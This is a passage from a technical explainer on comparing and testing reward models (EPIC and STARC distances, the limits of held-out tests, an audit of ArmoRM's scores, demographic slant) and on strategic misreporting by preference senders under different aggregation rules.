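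$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The table compares several reward functions with the sender's, giving the three headache answers equal weight.

| Reward function | Thorough | Cautious | Brief | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times larger, plus 5 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Top two answers swapped | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Order reversed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For longer tasks, EPIC also removes potential shaping, the bonuses that a model gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. It replaces each reward with

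$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If $R$ consists only of potential shaping, all the terms cancel and the result is zero.

EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it counts redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action, as a real difference between reward functions. STARC (standardized reward comparison), which Joar Skalse, Gleave and others introduced in 2023, ignores redistribution. It averages each action's reward over the possible results according to their probabilities, removes potential shaping, and rescales both functions to the same size before comparing them.

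Of the two senders with the follow-up question, only one minds losing users, but both value asking equally when 80% of users reply. The STARC distance between their reward functions is then zero. When only half reply, the two senders want opposite policies, and the distance is at its maximum. The receiver should therefore calculate the distance for its own users, not the sender's.

Skalse, Gleave and their coauthors proved that STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible harm. If the distance between two reward functions is small, no policy change that does better on one can do much worse on the other, whereas a large distance means that some such change will.

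Calculating either distance requires both functions' rewards for the same responses, so a receiver that has only preference labels can't do it. The sender can score responses that the receiver supplies, or compare its own scores with ones the receiver sends, without sharing its weights. For language models, the organizations can only estimate either distance, because nobody can score every possible response, and the estimate depends heavily on which responses they choose.

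### What a held-out test can miss

Most developers use a simpler check: they hold back some of the labeled pairs when training the reward model, then count how often its rankings match the labels. This measures agreement on typical responses, but training a model with those rewards then favors responses with unusually high scores.

Suppose a reward model is right about everything except one kind of bad answer, which the base model gives once in 10,000 tries. The other answers all deserve the same reward, but the reward model scores the bad one a point higher than the rest. A test of 1,000 pairs from the base model would contain no such answer 82% of the time, and if one appeared, agreement would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet with $\beta = 10$, training multiplies the odds of the bad answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the trained policy gives it 69% of the time.

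Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and others proved a general result of this kind in 2024. If a reward model's average error on the test data is low enough, a policy trained on it will be close to the best one. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic kinds of test data on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a bad policy. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the base model doesn't remove the problem. The two copied reward models are a practical example, since they agreed with the original about equally often but taught opposite faults.

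A better test uses responses from the trained model. The receiver can train a policy, ask the sender to judge a sample of the policy's highest-scoring responses, and repeat this as training goes on. This is more work for the sender, but it covers the responses that users will see.

### Nineteen named scores

The choice of test data can also determine whether a score seems meaningful. An informal audit of ArmoRM checked whether each of its 19 scores was higher for the response people had preferred. To pass, a score was supposed to be right for at least 65% of pairs and by a reliable margin.

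| Test data | Pairs | Scores that passed, according to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, with pairs designed to test particular abilities | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2, with separate ratings for five qualities | 799 | 18 of 19 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | 800 | 1 of 19 |

A developer would conclude that nearly all the scores worked if it tested only on RewardBench, and that almost none did if it tested only on Anthropic's data. The verbosity score helps explain the gap. It was higher for the preferred response in only 39% of Anthropic's pairs, but in HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, it was higher for the wordier response 95% of the time. The score seems to measure verbosity well, and Anthropic's reviewers apparently didn't want more of it. Because most of ArmoRM's raw scores rise with verbosity, many of the others may also have matched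 the reviewers' preferences less often for this reason.

The exact counts in the audit deserve little weight. The audit reports results for scores called "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", none of which appear in Wang and colleagues' published list. The one score that passed on Anthropic's data was "readability", but ArmoRM's only readability score is for code. Four of the five HelpSteer2 results that the audit gives in detail are below its 65% threshold. HelpSteer2 also isn't a fully independent test, since ArmoRM learned five of its scores from an earlier dataset in the same series.

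The broader warning still seems right. Testing whether a score measures what its name suggests requires different data from testing whether the sender's overall preferences follow that score. A receiver that relies on a "safety" score should test it on pairs that differ in safety and little else.

### Whose opinions a reward model reflects

Agreement with an average reviewer can also hide whose views the reward model reflects. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer to multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Yang converted the scores into percentages and rated how well they matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (as different as possible) to 1 (identical).

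The overall match depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, which covers people from many countries, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the seven models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Their rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and almost unrelated for US citizenship (0.05). On the US surveys, the models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education.

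Prompting a reward model to reflect a particular group's views made little difference. Yang tried three kinds of prompt, including a short biography and an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and most models matched the group's views at least as well without them. A sender therefore can't rely on a prompt to correct a reward model's slant.

The overall match is hard to interpret because the percentages depend on the scale of the scores, which preference labels may not determine. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%, but tripling them gives 95%, 5% and 0.2%. This might also explain some of the agreement about groups. If a reward model's scores are close together, it gives every answer a similar percentage and best matches the groups that are most evenly split, whatever their opinions. Yang's models are also fairly old, with most of the data from 2024, and the study didn't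 train policies on them. The method is still a useful check for a sender that knows whose views it wants to pass on.

### When it pays to misreport

All these methods assume that the sender reports its preferences honestly, but even a lone sender can have a reason not to. Suppose it wants the thorough headache answer 93% of the time and knows that the receiver trains with $\beta = 1$. Reporting its true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would produce that answer only 53% of the time, but claiming 6, 3 and 0 would produce it 93% of the time. The receiver can remove this incentive by asking the sender how often the model should give each answer.

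The problem is harder when several senders want different things. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that ordinary reward training can encourage misreporting because it works like a Borda count. On the panel of five, three reviewers ranked the thorough answer first, but the cautious answer had the higher average win rate, 70% to 60%. If two of those three falsely ranked the cautious answer last, its win rate would fall to 50% and the thorough answer would come first.

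Methods that add up the strength of people's preferences are also vulnerable. In an example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), one lab values only detail and another values only caution. The receiver picks the answer with the higher total value.

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Total if both are honest | Total if the first lab claims to dislike caution |
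|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Detailed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first lab cancels out the second lab's preference by claiming to dislike caution as much as it likes detail. The first lab then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing. The researchers prove that under this kind of method, a single dishonest participant can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

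A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ participants, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. Their proof uses Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem about voting, which implies that the rule must either follow one fixed participant or choose between two fixed options.

Choosing the participant at random is fairer but no better for welfare in the worst case. Suppose each of five labs has a favorite answer worth 1 to itself and 0 to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to every lab. A receiver that follows a randomly chosen lab always gives that lab's favorite, for an average value of 0.2 per lab. The labs have no reason to lie, but they never get the compromise.

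Better results are possible under stronger assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each participant values each feature of a response, then use the median for each feature. If three labs weight detail at −1, 0.2 and 2, the median is 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 if the third lab claims 20 instead. The average would rise from 0.4 to 6.4. The most a participant can gain by lying roughly halves each time the receiver collects four times as many labels. With enough participants and enough labels from each, welfare approaches the best possible.

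The guarantee holds only if the receiver's model can adjust every feature independently, so that adding detail never makes an answer longer or less cautious. That is doubtful for real text. The median also ignores how strongly people feel, which is why it is hard to manipulate.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that every strategyproof rule works like a menu. The other participants' reports determine which results are available to you, and you get your favorite among them. In the median example, the first two labs' reports let the third choose a weight from −1 to 0.2. Nobody has yet found a complete description of the rules of this kind.

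One such rule takes a vote on each prompt. If the model chooses between only two responses, participants gain nothing by exaggerating because each has one vote, and no single participant decides every outcome. But voting again discards the strength of preferences. The few patients at risk from a drug interaction would lose the vote to everyone who finds the warning slightly annoying.

When claims can be checked later, the receiver can reward accuracy instead. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider people who report on matters such as traffic jams, which road sensors confirm afterward. Their method gives more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. They prove that people who want influence then do best by reporting honestly, and that the method's average shortfall compared with the most accurate person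 shrinks toward zero. A receiver could weight senders this way on claims about maximum doses, but not on how cautious a model should be, because no later measurement will show who was right.
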